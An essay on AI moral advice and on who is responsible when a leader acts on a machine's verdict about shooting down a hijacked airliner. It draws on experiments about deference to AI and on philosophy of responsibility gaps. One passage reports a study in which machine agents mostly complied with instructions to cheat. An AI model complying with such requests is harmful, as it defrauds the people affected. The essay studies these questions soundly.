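When asked directly, people say they trust human moral advisers more than AI ones. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about human or AI advisers who either supported or opposed sacrificing someone to save others. Across the studies, participants trusted AI advisers less even when the advice was the same. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI to be more utilitarian than people are. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. The University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, adds that utilitarian advisers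 also lost trust when they put a larger number of strangers ahead of people closer to home.

People would probably distrust an AI's verdict in favour of shooting down the airliner, both because the advice is utilitarian and because it comes from an AI. This suggests that they would also ignore it.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people can distrust moral advice and still be influenced by it. In their first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, in favour of either the selfish or the generous option, and were told that it came from ChatGPT or from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read the selfish advice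 gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the generous advice. There was no detectable difference in influence between the chatbot and the philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, by 58 points to 51.

The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. The 490 participants judged a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then judged the dilemma again after reading the chatbot's advice on it. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version's advice an average of −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the good version. But the two versions' advice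 on the dilemma changed participants' answers by about the same amount, with an average change of 18.5 points out of 100 across both.

These participants followed a chatbot with a terrible record about as readily as one with a good record, which is a problem for the track-record argument for deference. But the advice on the dilemma itself was sensible in both versions, and after reading it people raised their rating of the chatbot with the terrible record to about zero, so they may have thought it had improved.

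### Bare verdicts and bad reasons

If people are persuaded by reasons, they should respond more to advice that includes them. In their third study, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice in one of three forms. Some read a recommendation with good reasons. Others read the same recommendation with a neutral restatement of the facts, of similar length, in place of the reasons. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

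The good reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. Across those two groups, answers became about 8 points more selfish. The absurd reasons backfired and made answers about 7 points more generous, though the researchers hadn't predicted this. Participants did notice the good reasons and were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and defer to it if it does.

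An experiment in Russia found that reasons matter a lot. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem. One group answered without outside influence. Another joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only the "AI's" answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers had the actors and the "AI" give answers that went against accepted moral norms.

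According to Venerina and colleagues, the "AI" that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and much more than the "AI" that gave none. The difference between the two machines was 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The actors' influence was shallower. In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with under 3 per cent in the group that heard the "AI" give reasons.

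The experiment's result deserves less weight than the British one because its measure of conformity may be backwards. The researchers calculated how far each person's answers were from reference answers and treated a small distance as conformity. But they say the reference answers came from the group with no outside influence. If that group mostly rejected the scripted answers, a small distance would seem to mean that people had *resisted* the influence.

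If it is right, the two findings may still be consistent. Advice to sell a laptop for more money needs little defence, whereas advice that offends people's moral sense might look like a mistake until somebody explains it. None of these experiments varied both the reasons and how shocking the advice was, so this explanation is a guess. If it is correct, a bare verdict of "shoot" might have little effect on a head of government inclined to spare the plane, but a language model can supply reasons for almost any verdict.

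### The robot that disagreed at random

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for something very similar in simulated drone strikes. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

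| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare | 62% | 67% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, people changed their identification at most about 2 per cent of the time. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and more humanlike robots had only slightly more influence.

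It could be reasonable for participants to change their answers, because they had seen the pictures only briefly and didn't know that the robot was guessing. But if two equally good judges disagree, there is no reason to side with either. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, although it had told them it could make mistakes and they never found out whether it was right. Here, people who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often.

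The robot's advice was about a fact, whether the people in the picture were enemies, and not about whether killing them was right. In the airliner case, this corresponds to estimating where the plane is heading. A leader has the best reasons to defer on that part of the verdict, but the experiment suggests she could easily defer too much. Participants did show some reluctance to kill, since they were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the people in the picture as civilians.

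### Cadets, officers and heads of government

Most of these participants were volunteers judging invented cases. Krügel's participants earned $1.25 for about five minutes. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested people closer to real decision-makers: 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. The cadets worked on simulated command tasks for three months, and 41 of them had a humanoid robot as their adviser while the other 21 had a person.

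The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live (about 4 million deaths). They chose an option, and then their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. They chose again, and the same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, after which they chose a third time.

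Nearly half the cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person). The median choice moved one step along the scale, towards more civilian deaths and fewer deaths overall. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer. Hardly any said they had simply done as the adviser asked, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another accepted part of the argument from numbers but still saw the wrong in it. That cadet moved towards the option with the fewest deaths but stopped short of it, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

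The study can't show how lasting or how strong the machine's influence was. No group chose three times without advice, and the recommendation to protect civilians always came last. Some cadets may have gone back to their first answer because they reconsidered rather than because of the new advice. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the robot and the human adviser.

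Cadets aren't commanders either, and none of these experiments tested a serving officer, minister or official. Holbrook and colleagues call for studies of people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. A head of government has advisers who can object and lawyers who can tell her what the constitution forbids. She also knows that real people will die and that she will have to defend her decision for years. All this might make her more careful than a volunteer, but it might also make the verdict more tempting, because she could cite it in her defence. Her staff might not be much of a check if they had consulted the same system.

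The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to leaders. The gap between what people say about a machine and what they do with its advice is more likely to hold for them, since it appeared among both British volunteers and American cadets.

### Who gets punished when a machine fails

Pointing to a machine may help people avoid punishment. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to let their own answers determine another person's payment or to delegate the task. Some could delegate only to another participant and the others only to an algorithm, which the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4, depending on whether the decision-maker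 had delegated and whether the result was good or bad.

When the result was bad, people who had delegated to the algorithm received an average bonus of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group who had failed on their own. Delegating to another person brought no clear benefit: those who did so received an average of €0.83, compared with €0.73 for those in their group who had failed on their own. When the result was good, delegating made no statistically clear difference in either group.

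So people treated decision-makers more leniently when a machine had failed on their behalf, but the evidence is thin. The 44-cent advantage only just reached statistical significance. The researchers didn't directly test whether it was larger than the 10-cent advantage from delegating to a person, and they say that others need to replicate the finding. Participants also didn't seem to exploit the advantage. More of them delegated to the algorithm than to a person (56 per cent compared with 46), but that difference could easily be chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

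In the 2021 version of *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl say that delegating to a machine helps people rid themselves of guilt. In the published version (2022), they say it helps people avoid punishment. The second claim fits the experiment better, because the experiment measured what other people did to the decision-makers, not how the decision-makers felt. The distinction matters for Walzer, who wanted leaders to face a penalty set by others. If the public is more lenient towards a leader who used a machine, whether or not she deserves it, that penalty shrinks.

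The participants who delegated gave up the task completely, and the task was a logic puzzle. Delegating in this way is more like approving an air-defence system that fires by itself than like hearing a machine's verdict and then giving the order. A head of government who took a machine's advice would still have made the final decision, and the public might judge her more harshly for it.

Delegating to a person also risks a refusal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes an experiment in which people instructed human or machine agents, and some asked them to cheat. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the machines overwhelmingly complied. The human agents were much more likely to refuse and act honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. A fighter pilot might likewise refuse to fire on the airliner, but an automatic system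 would fire unless somebody had designed it not to.

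## Does following the machine relieve the leader of guilt?

In the puzzle experiment at a German university, people were more lenient toward those whose algorithm had failed than toward those who had failed by themselves. The experiment measured how people assign blame, which doesn't settle how they should. The philosopher John Danaher thinks we should sometimes let a machine make a terrible choice and hold nobody responsible for it. The philosopher Christine Susienka thinks the people affected by such a choice have a claim to a human being who bears its weight. Neither writes about heads of government, so applying their arguments to the airliner case goes further than they do.

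### Why a responsibility gap might be welcome

A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Most philosophers who write about such gaps want to close them, or deny that they exist. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should welcome some of them.

Danaher starts with tragic choices, where we can satisfy one moral obligation or value only by sacrificing another. Following Bernard Williams, he compares these with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. If you think you married on a Friday and then discover that the date on the certificate was a Saturday, you drop the belief entirely. If you want both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, and you choose Aruba, you may well still want New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire. A doctor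 who can save only one of two patients still feels the obligation to the other. Danaher adds two reasons from Lisa Tessman why tragic choices might be common: values such as freedom and security have no common scale, and one person cannot replace another.

For readers who doubt this, Danaher falls back on the claim that a choice can burden us even if it only *seems* tragic. That is true, but it weakens the argument. If the passengers' families have no real complaint, a head of government who can't sleep because of her decision is making a mistake, and reading Kai Nielsen might help her as much as delegating the decision to a machine would.

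According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. Some practise *illusionism*, persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic. A leader might tell herself that the passengers were as good as dead. This spares her distress and may prevent paralysis, but she has to suppress the truth, and the illusion may not last. Others turn to *delegation* and get someone or something else to choose. Two farmers who can't agree on a fair way to divide a field can go to an arbitrator, who does the moral reasoning for them. The third way, which Danaher calls *responsibilisation*, is to make the choice and live with it. This develops a person's moral agency, but it can bring her more blame than she deserves, since people may punish her just for resolving the conflict in a way they dislike.

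Delegating a decision to other people shifts the burden onto them. Facebook's content moderators, for example, suffer psychological harm from viewing traumatic material so that everyone else doesn't have to see it. A machine can choose without suffering. Danaher concludes that delegating to machines has the usual benefits with less harm, but only if we don't trace the responsibility back to a human afterwards, because that would restore the burden. Most of the reduction in harm comes beforehand, when people accept that it isn't their job to make this choice.

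The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) describes research finding that people eagerly hand over decisions that affect others, especially when all the options are unattractive. Fear of blame only partly explained this, because leaders still tended to delegate when nobody would know who had made the decision. Danaher counts the appeal of delegation in its favour, but it is also a reason for caution, since someone who badly wants to avoid a decision is a poor judge of whether she should make it herself.

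Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and machines that can't suffer, and he accepts that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to judge for themselves. He says we should delegate only when we are confident that the system is reliable and that it engages with the moral trade-offs. No present system clearly meets that condition for the airliner. Arkin's governor checks a strike against fixed rules, a language model can describe the trade-off without having weighed it, and we have no agreed set of right answers to test either against. So Danaher's argument doesn't support handing the airliner decision to a machine today, though it might support doing so later if the rest of the argument holds.

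### Does choosing to delegate keep all the responsibility?

If the aim is to spare people a terrible choice, tossing a coin would be simpler than using a machine. Danaher discusses the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, who defend lotteries for some cases of this kind, such as three sailors drawing lots on a raft that can carry only two. He agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, but he thinks they suit cases where the considerations are evenly balanced. When a government divides money among hospitals, the options aren't equal and there is a lot to weigh, so it makes sense to use something that can weigh it. The same goes for the airliner case, which hardly anyone, absolutist or utilitarian, would decide by tossing a coin.

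In *The Control Paradox*, Ezio Di Nucci (2020) makes the more damaging objection that nobody can get rid of responsibility by giving a choice to a machine. In an example Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine decide how much to spend on treating different illnesses, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had made the allocation themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why they should be any less responsible when they chose to delegate it.

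Danaher offers three replies. He thinks a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows isn't. When the farmers go to an arbitrator, their decision is separate from the arbitrator's, and that separation is the point of arbitration. He also thinks that anyone who appreciates how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame people for delegating them. Finally, he doubts that there was much responsibility to lose. If a choice has no clearly correct answer, he says, it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome, whether or not a machine is involved.

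The arbitrator case is a poor analogy for the airliner case. The farmers are dividing their own field, and both have agreed to accept the result. The head of government would be delegating a decision about other people's lives, and the passengers have not agreed to accept the result. The arbitrator is also a person who can take responsibility for the ruling, so someone is still responsible when the farmers give up the choice.

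If nobody should be responsible for a tragic choice, a leader who makes the choice herself is as blameless as one who delegates it, and she doesn't need the machine. Danaher half accepts this, since he hopes machines will break our habit of blaming people for such choices. The claim that nobody should be responsible also fits badly with what he says about lotteries. A machine is better than a coin only if one option might be better than the others. But if one is, nobody can plead that there was no correct answer. A dirty-hands decision has a correct answer by definition, because there is something the leader ought to do.

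Danaher's insistence on reliability also causes a problem for his argument. Responsibility gaps are most plausible when a machine does something nobody could have foreseen. If an air-defence system destroyed a plane because of a fault no test would have revealed, it might be unfair to blame the leader who approved it. But suppose the system works as she was told it would, and shoots down hijacked airliners when enough people on the ground are at risk. She foresaw deaths like these when she approved it. The more reliable the system is, the smaller the responsibility gap. Wood (2024) similarly argues that there will almost always be people who are obviously responsible for deploying autonomous weapons and for everything that follows. "Everything" may be too strong, given freak malfunctions, but these killings wouldn't be malfunctions. Di Nucci seems to be right about the airliner, even if he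 is wrong about delegation in general.

### Agency laundering

A leader might also use a machine to hide a choice she has made herself. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she leaves the decision to a committee and fills it with people she knows agree with her. When others complain, she says that it was the committee's decision.

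On their definition, someone launders her agency if all of these are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She gives another person, process or machine a causal part in them.
3. She presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or something similar.
4. This obscures her own part in causing the outcome.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for what happened.

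Rubel and colleagues hold that being responsible for something means that other people may ask you for your reasons, and that laundering is wrong mainly because it stops them from asking. The chair launders her agency even if the subject deserved to go. A head of government could likewise launder a decision to shoot that was correct.

They contrast her with a chair who also knows how any committee would vote, but appoints one because she believes in running the department democratically. That chair has to account only for forming the committee. This supports Danaher a little, because it shows that some delegation is honest. For example, a government might adopt an automatic air-defence system because ministers can't react fast enough. But if it picked a supplier because the software had a low k, and then praised the system's neutrality, it would be laundering.

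Danaher replies that laundering is a problem only if somebody ought to be responsible for the choice, which depends on the doubtful claim about tragic choices. His practical suggestions are better. He wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of agency. He also suggests compensating victims from a social insurance fund if the decision to delegate does serious harm that nobody anticipated. A fund could pay the passengers' families quickly and without a trial, but they wouldn't learn from the payment why the government had been willing to kill their relatives.

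Rubel and colleagues point out that talk of responsibility gaps can itself be a form of laundering. They imagine a manufacturer that sells a robotic toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the toy injures a child this way and the manufacturer says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have predicted the injury, it is drawing attention away from its own decision to sell the toy.

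### Writing the trade-off down

Delegating to a machine may even make a tragic choice harder to ignore. A cabinet can approve a policy of acting "proportionately" without defining the word, but someone programming the threshold rule has to choose a value for k. Danaher illustrates the problem with COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that a scoring system can't meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once. Human judges face the same conflict, but they can gloss over it in their own reasoning.

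Danaher concedes that this openness can be a good thing, but says engineers can also build systems that are as vague about their trade-offs as people are. He thinks that in tragic cases we might prefer such a system because it is opaque. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If nobody can see how much weight a system gives the passengers, it is hard to be confident that it engages with the trade-off. A government that chose an opaque system to avoid finding out would come very close to laundering its agency.

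### Keeping wrongdoing out of someone's life

There may be a reason to welcome responsibility gaps even if Danaher's argument fails. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. It can lead to punishment and a guilty conscience, but they follow Victor Tadros in thinking that it is also bad in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out which. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that she wasn't the attacker.

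Munch and colleagues' main example is a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who gets financial aid. If both would make the same mistakes, the officials would be responsible for theirs and have worse lives because of it, while nobody would be responsible for the system's. This gives the government one reason to prefer the system, though other reasons may outweigh it. Unlike Danaher's argument, theirs doesn't require the choice to be tragic or the officials to feel bad about it. They think even racist recruiters who enjoy rejecting black applicants would have better lives if a machine replaced them.

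One objection is that officials would also lose the credit for their correct decisions. Munch and colleagues answer that avoiding wrongdoing may matter more than doing right, and that the objection fails anyway when mistakes are common. If a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10, someone who is right four times in ten averages −2 per decision, compared with 0 when following a machine.

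Their argument is about mistakes, but it may apply more strongly to dirty hands. An official can avoid wrongdoing by deciding every application correctly, but a head of government who shoots down the airliner wrongs the passengers even if her decision is correct.

Keeping the wrong out of her own life is still a weak reason for a leader to hand over the choice. Munch and colleagues assume that responsibility gaps exist and that people can create them on purpose, which Di Nucci would deny. Anna's parents would hardly be relieved to learn that she had sent a robot to attack Dora. Even if delegating worked, the leader's life is only one of thousands at stake, and she sought the office. She might also object to being protected from her own job. Munch and colleagues accept that doctors could fairly complain of paternalism if a hospital replaced them for their own good.

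### Bearing the weight

Danaher treats the burden of choosing as bad for whoever has to choose. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), thinks that the people affected by the choice have a right to have someone bear that burden. On her view, a defendant sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from somebody who understands what the sentence means for his particular life. Her objection to letting a machine decide would stand even if human experts agreed that its decisions were correct.

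Susienka bases this on what Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, the respect people are entitled to simply because they are moral agents. To show it, someone has to *endorse* the decision and not just report it. If a judge reads out a sentence chosen by a program without making it her own, she has told the defendant the result but hasn't taken responsibility for applying it to him. In Susienka's view, the program can't do that for her because it has no self-consciousness, doesn't share our vulnerability, and judges people by data about others who resemble them.

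She thinks people who hand over such decisions lose something too. Judges who have to face the people they sentence keep asking whether the law is right, and citizens who leave hard questions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society. Having an official sign off on the output doesn't reassure her, because she doubts that officials would often overrule it. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a report for the Council of Europe, that they could become "moral crumple zones" whose main role is to take the blame.

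But Susienka accepts that a machine might sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and thinks the public should discuss which ones.

Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens. She excludes autonomous weapons, partly because decisions about them are often rushed and partly because her cases rest on existing relationships. The airliner decision is also rushed, and the leader has less of a relationship with the passengers. A judge sees the defendant and hears about his life, but a head of government with ten minutes has at most a list of names, so the passengers are largely a number to her, as they are to the machine. She can't explain her decision to them either, and if she gives the order, they will never know whether it came from a person.

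Other parts of the argument apply better to a head of government. Like a judge, she holds an office that gives her duties to particular people. Many of the passengers may be citizens she is supposed to protect, and she would be using the state's weapons against them. The people in the stadium have a similar claim on her, because an automatic system that held fire would let them die without anyone having faced the decision. If she gave the order, she can tell the passengers' families afterwards that she knew there were 160 people on the plane and decided to shoot. If she had only approved an air-defence system two years earlier, she could tell them that she had accepted the risk of such a case, but not that she had considered these passengers.

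The judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court would say that a human decision isn't enough. The law they struck down left the decision to a minister, and they thought an order to shoot down the plane would still treat the passengers as objects. If they were right, respect for the passengers might require a human to decide, but it would also require that person to decide against shooting.

If a machine judged better than leaders do, letting leaders decide alone would lead to more wrong decisions, each killing many people. Many passengers would probably give up some recognition for a better chance of survival. But a leader can often give them both by asking for the machine's verdict and then making a decision she is prepared to call her own. Susienka's argument is therefore a strong reason for leaders to keep the choice, but not much of a reason to refuse the machine's advice.

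### Taking the advice and giving the order

A head of government who hears the verdict "right" and then orders the plane shot down hasn't obviously delegated anything. Danaher's wording leaves some room for doubt, because he counts it as delegation when someone else's reasoning "significantly supplements" one's own. But his reply to Di Nucci requires some distance between the decision to delegate and the tragic choice, and here there is none. She could have ignored the verdict, so she can't say the choice wasn't hers to make. The position would be different if a law bound her to follow the verdict, but then she would only be passing on the machine's decision, much as if the system had fired by itself.

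Relying on advice can still excuse a mistake. If a system with an excellent record told her that shooting was right when it was wrong, she could fairly say that she had made an honest mistake for good reasons. We excuse doctors who rely on a reputable laboratory in the same way. But the guilt in a dirty-hands case doesn't come from a mistake. If the verdict was correct, she knowingly killed 160 innocent people and was right to do it. Even a perfect adviser would therefore give her no excuse, because there would be no mistake to blame on it.

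She also has to give her reasons, and a case that Rubel and colleagues discuss shows how advice can interfere with that. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS had rated him high-risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him in the maximum range. Rubel and colleagues think this wasn't agency laundering, because the judge also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct and history, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court made clear that trial courts couldn't let the scores decide a sentence. If the judge had thought the case through but written only that he agreed with the program's rating, he would have been laundering his agency.

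A head of government who told the families only that the system had judged the shooting right would be hiding her own part in the decision. She should give her reasons if she had any. If she had none because ten minutes wasn't long enough, she should say that she couldn't tell what was right and trusted the system's record. She might also be tempted to invent good reasons afterwards, which would hide the machine's part instead. Rubel and colleagues consider whether Loomis's judge might have done this, and the experiments on moral advice suggest that she could do it without noticing.

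She might also have reasons but never have examined the values behind them. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, asks whether someone can keep the power to overrule an AI system, and stay answerable for the result, without ever judging the values that frame the decision. A leader who checked the radar data and the arithmetic but took k from the software would fit that description. She would have had less to do with the decision than she thought, but she could hardly offer that to the families as a defence.

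### If the machine talks her out of it

Suppose the system also tells the head of government that she has nothing to feel guilty about, and she believes it. In Danaher's terms, this is illusionism, with the machine supplying the illusion. He finds illusionism morally the least attractive of the three strategies and recommends a different kind of relief.

It would be good for the leader to lose guilt she didn't deserve. In her Jotwell review of Danaher's paper, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof recalls an argument against putting steering wheels in fully autonomous cars. After a fatal crash, the person inside would blame herself for not taking over, although no human could have reacted in time. A leader who had four seconds to stop an automatic missile launch might also need reassurance that she couldn't have acted in time.

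But the leader who gave the order had a choice, though only ten minutes to make it, and her guilt may be useful. It might lead her to make amends to the families, make her slower to give such an order again, or keep her asking how the hijackers got on board. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* warns that automated systems can alter our sense of responsibility, which it describes as involving critical thought about how our actions could affect others. A leader who feels no guilt after shooting down one airliner may be more willing to shoot down another.

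Guilt can also do harm, as Danaher would point out. Hijackers took several planes on 11 September 2001, and a head of government too distressed about the first to think about the second could not do her job. Her distress would be a reason to comfort her or let a deputy take over, but not to deceive her.

Whether she should feel guilty can't depend on whether guilt is useful because, as Walzer argues, guilt works only on people who believe they are guilty. If Nielsen is right, the machine has corrected her false belief that she is guilty, and the government will have to find another way to keep her careful. If Walzer is right, she still owes the families an apology and whatever repair is possible, but the machine has led her to believe she doesn't.

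## Who answers for the decision when a machine recommended it?

Besides an apology, the passengers' families may want the head of government to tell them who decided that 160 deaths were acceptable, whether anyone checked the radar data, and who will pay. She can answer some of these questions herself, but others are for the people who built, bought or ran the system. Philosophers developed the idea of a responsibility gap for machines that act by themselves, so it needs some adjusting when a person still gives the order.

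### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias (2004) named the gap in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

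A machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so no manual can fully describe it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed such errors beforehand, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

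In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist, since nobody would need the program if an expert were available. The airliner case does have a human in that position. But Matthias also says people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, and the head of government has ten minutes and no training in reading radar. She can overrule the system much more easily than she can tell whether it is right.

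His argument applies less strongly to most of today's AI advisers than to the lift. Developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before releasing it, so a government can test the version it will use, but it still can't work out the model's reasons from those settings.

### The bombed column

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), using a hypothetical autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't misidentified them. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when a machine made the decision.

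The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. And if the aircraft really does learn and choose for itself, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander seems a better candidate, because we hold artillery officers responsible when shells land off target, but Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, as shells do not, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. The aircraft itself can't be punished, because punishment involves suffering and a machine can't suffer. If engineers built one that could, in a way that demanded our sympathy, we would have to worry about its death as we do about a soldier's, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

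Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because someone must be able to take responsibility for each death in war. He argues that this is the least we owe an enemy, and that the grieving relatives of the dead are "entitled to an answer as to why they died".

Sparrow adds that a version of the problem remains when people make the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it isn't clear that we can blame the pilot for firing. The head of government is in much the same position with p, the chance that the plane will hit the stadium, but not with k, the extra weight that killing carries over failing to save. She could have thought about k on any day since she took office, so Sparrow's worry covers at most the factual part of her decision.

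### Bridges, drugs and killer robots

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that killer robots create a gap in responsibility. Sparrow had compared robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control completely but too young to be responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that when abducted children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, its leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible, along with the adults who helped him arm the children. They argue that people who give weapons to someone unfit to use them are responsible for what follows, and that the same goes for those who deploy a robot.

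Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in *blame*. Suppose engineers build a bridge to the proper standard, which they call its tolerance level, and it collapses in a once-in-300-years rainstorm. Nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used up resources needed elsewhere. Or suppose a malaria drug makes one patient in a thousand hallucinate. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it isn't to blame if the drug is worth having despite the risk. Likewise, nobody may be to blame if a robot kills some noncombatants, provided it puts them at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as technology allows.

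Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable but think this answer comes close to begging the question. Lawyers still disagree about whether anyone can set a standard of care for AI as engineers do for bridges. For moral verdicts, the objection that nobody can seems decisive. Without a set of correct answers to check a system's verdicts against, nobody can say whether it makes few enough mistakes to be acceptable.

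Tolerance levels also apply only to failures. Suppose the system works perfectly and shooting down the airliner is right. Simpson and Müller follow the philosopher Judith Thomson in saying that someone who permissibly overrides a right *infringes* it but doesn't *violate* it. They count a killing in war as unjust only if it violates a right. Here, that would mean the head of government had done the passengers no injustice, though Walzer would say she is still guilty.

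In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that the gap exists. As Danaher summarises the argument, either we can trace responsibility to people, or we can't and the demand that somebody be responsible is a mistake, so there is no gap in either case. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace Tigard's disagreement with Matthias and Sparrow to an older one. Matthias and Sparrow think a person must have certain capacities, such as control, before we may hold her responsible. Tigard follows P. F. Strawson, who thought that our practices of resenting, blaming and questioning one another determine who is responsible. Because those practices are flexible, Tigard expects them to adapt to new machines.

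The second half of that argument is too quick. If a government arranged matters so that nobody could answer for the passengers' deaths, it couldn't reply to their families that their demand had no suitable target, because that is their complaint. The first half is more promising, because we could trace responsibility to many people in the airliner case, although doing so takes work. *Mele's Digital Zygote* asks how penalties for designers could match the harm that a neural network actually caused, and points out that debugging a system afterwards doesn't stop companies from releasing unsafe ones. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that we routinely hold people responsible despite gaps in their knowledge and control, but objects that he doesn't explain what justifies the practice.

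### Blame, an account, compensation and prevention

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish blame, the ordinary duty to explain oneself to other people, the stricter duty of officials to explain themselves to the public, and the duty to prevent harm beforehand. They treat compensation as one of the purposes of blame, but the malaria drug shows that someone can owe it without being at fault. Four of these matter most for the airliner:

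| What someone owes | What it involves | The main threat to it when a leader gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Someone did wrong, knowingly or carelessly, and has no excuse | Everyone relied in good faith on someone else's work |
| A public account | An official explains and defends her decision to people who can question and judge her | Nobody knows why the system gave its verdict, or the supplier won't say |
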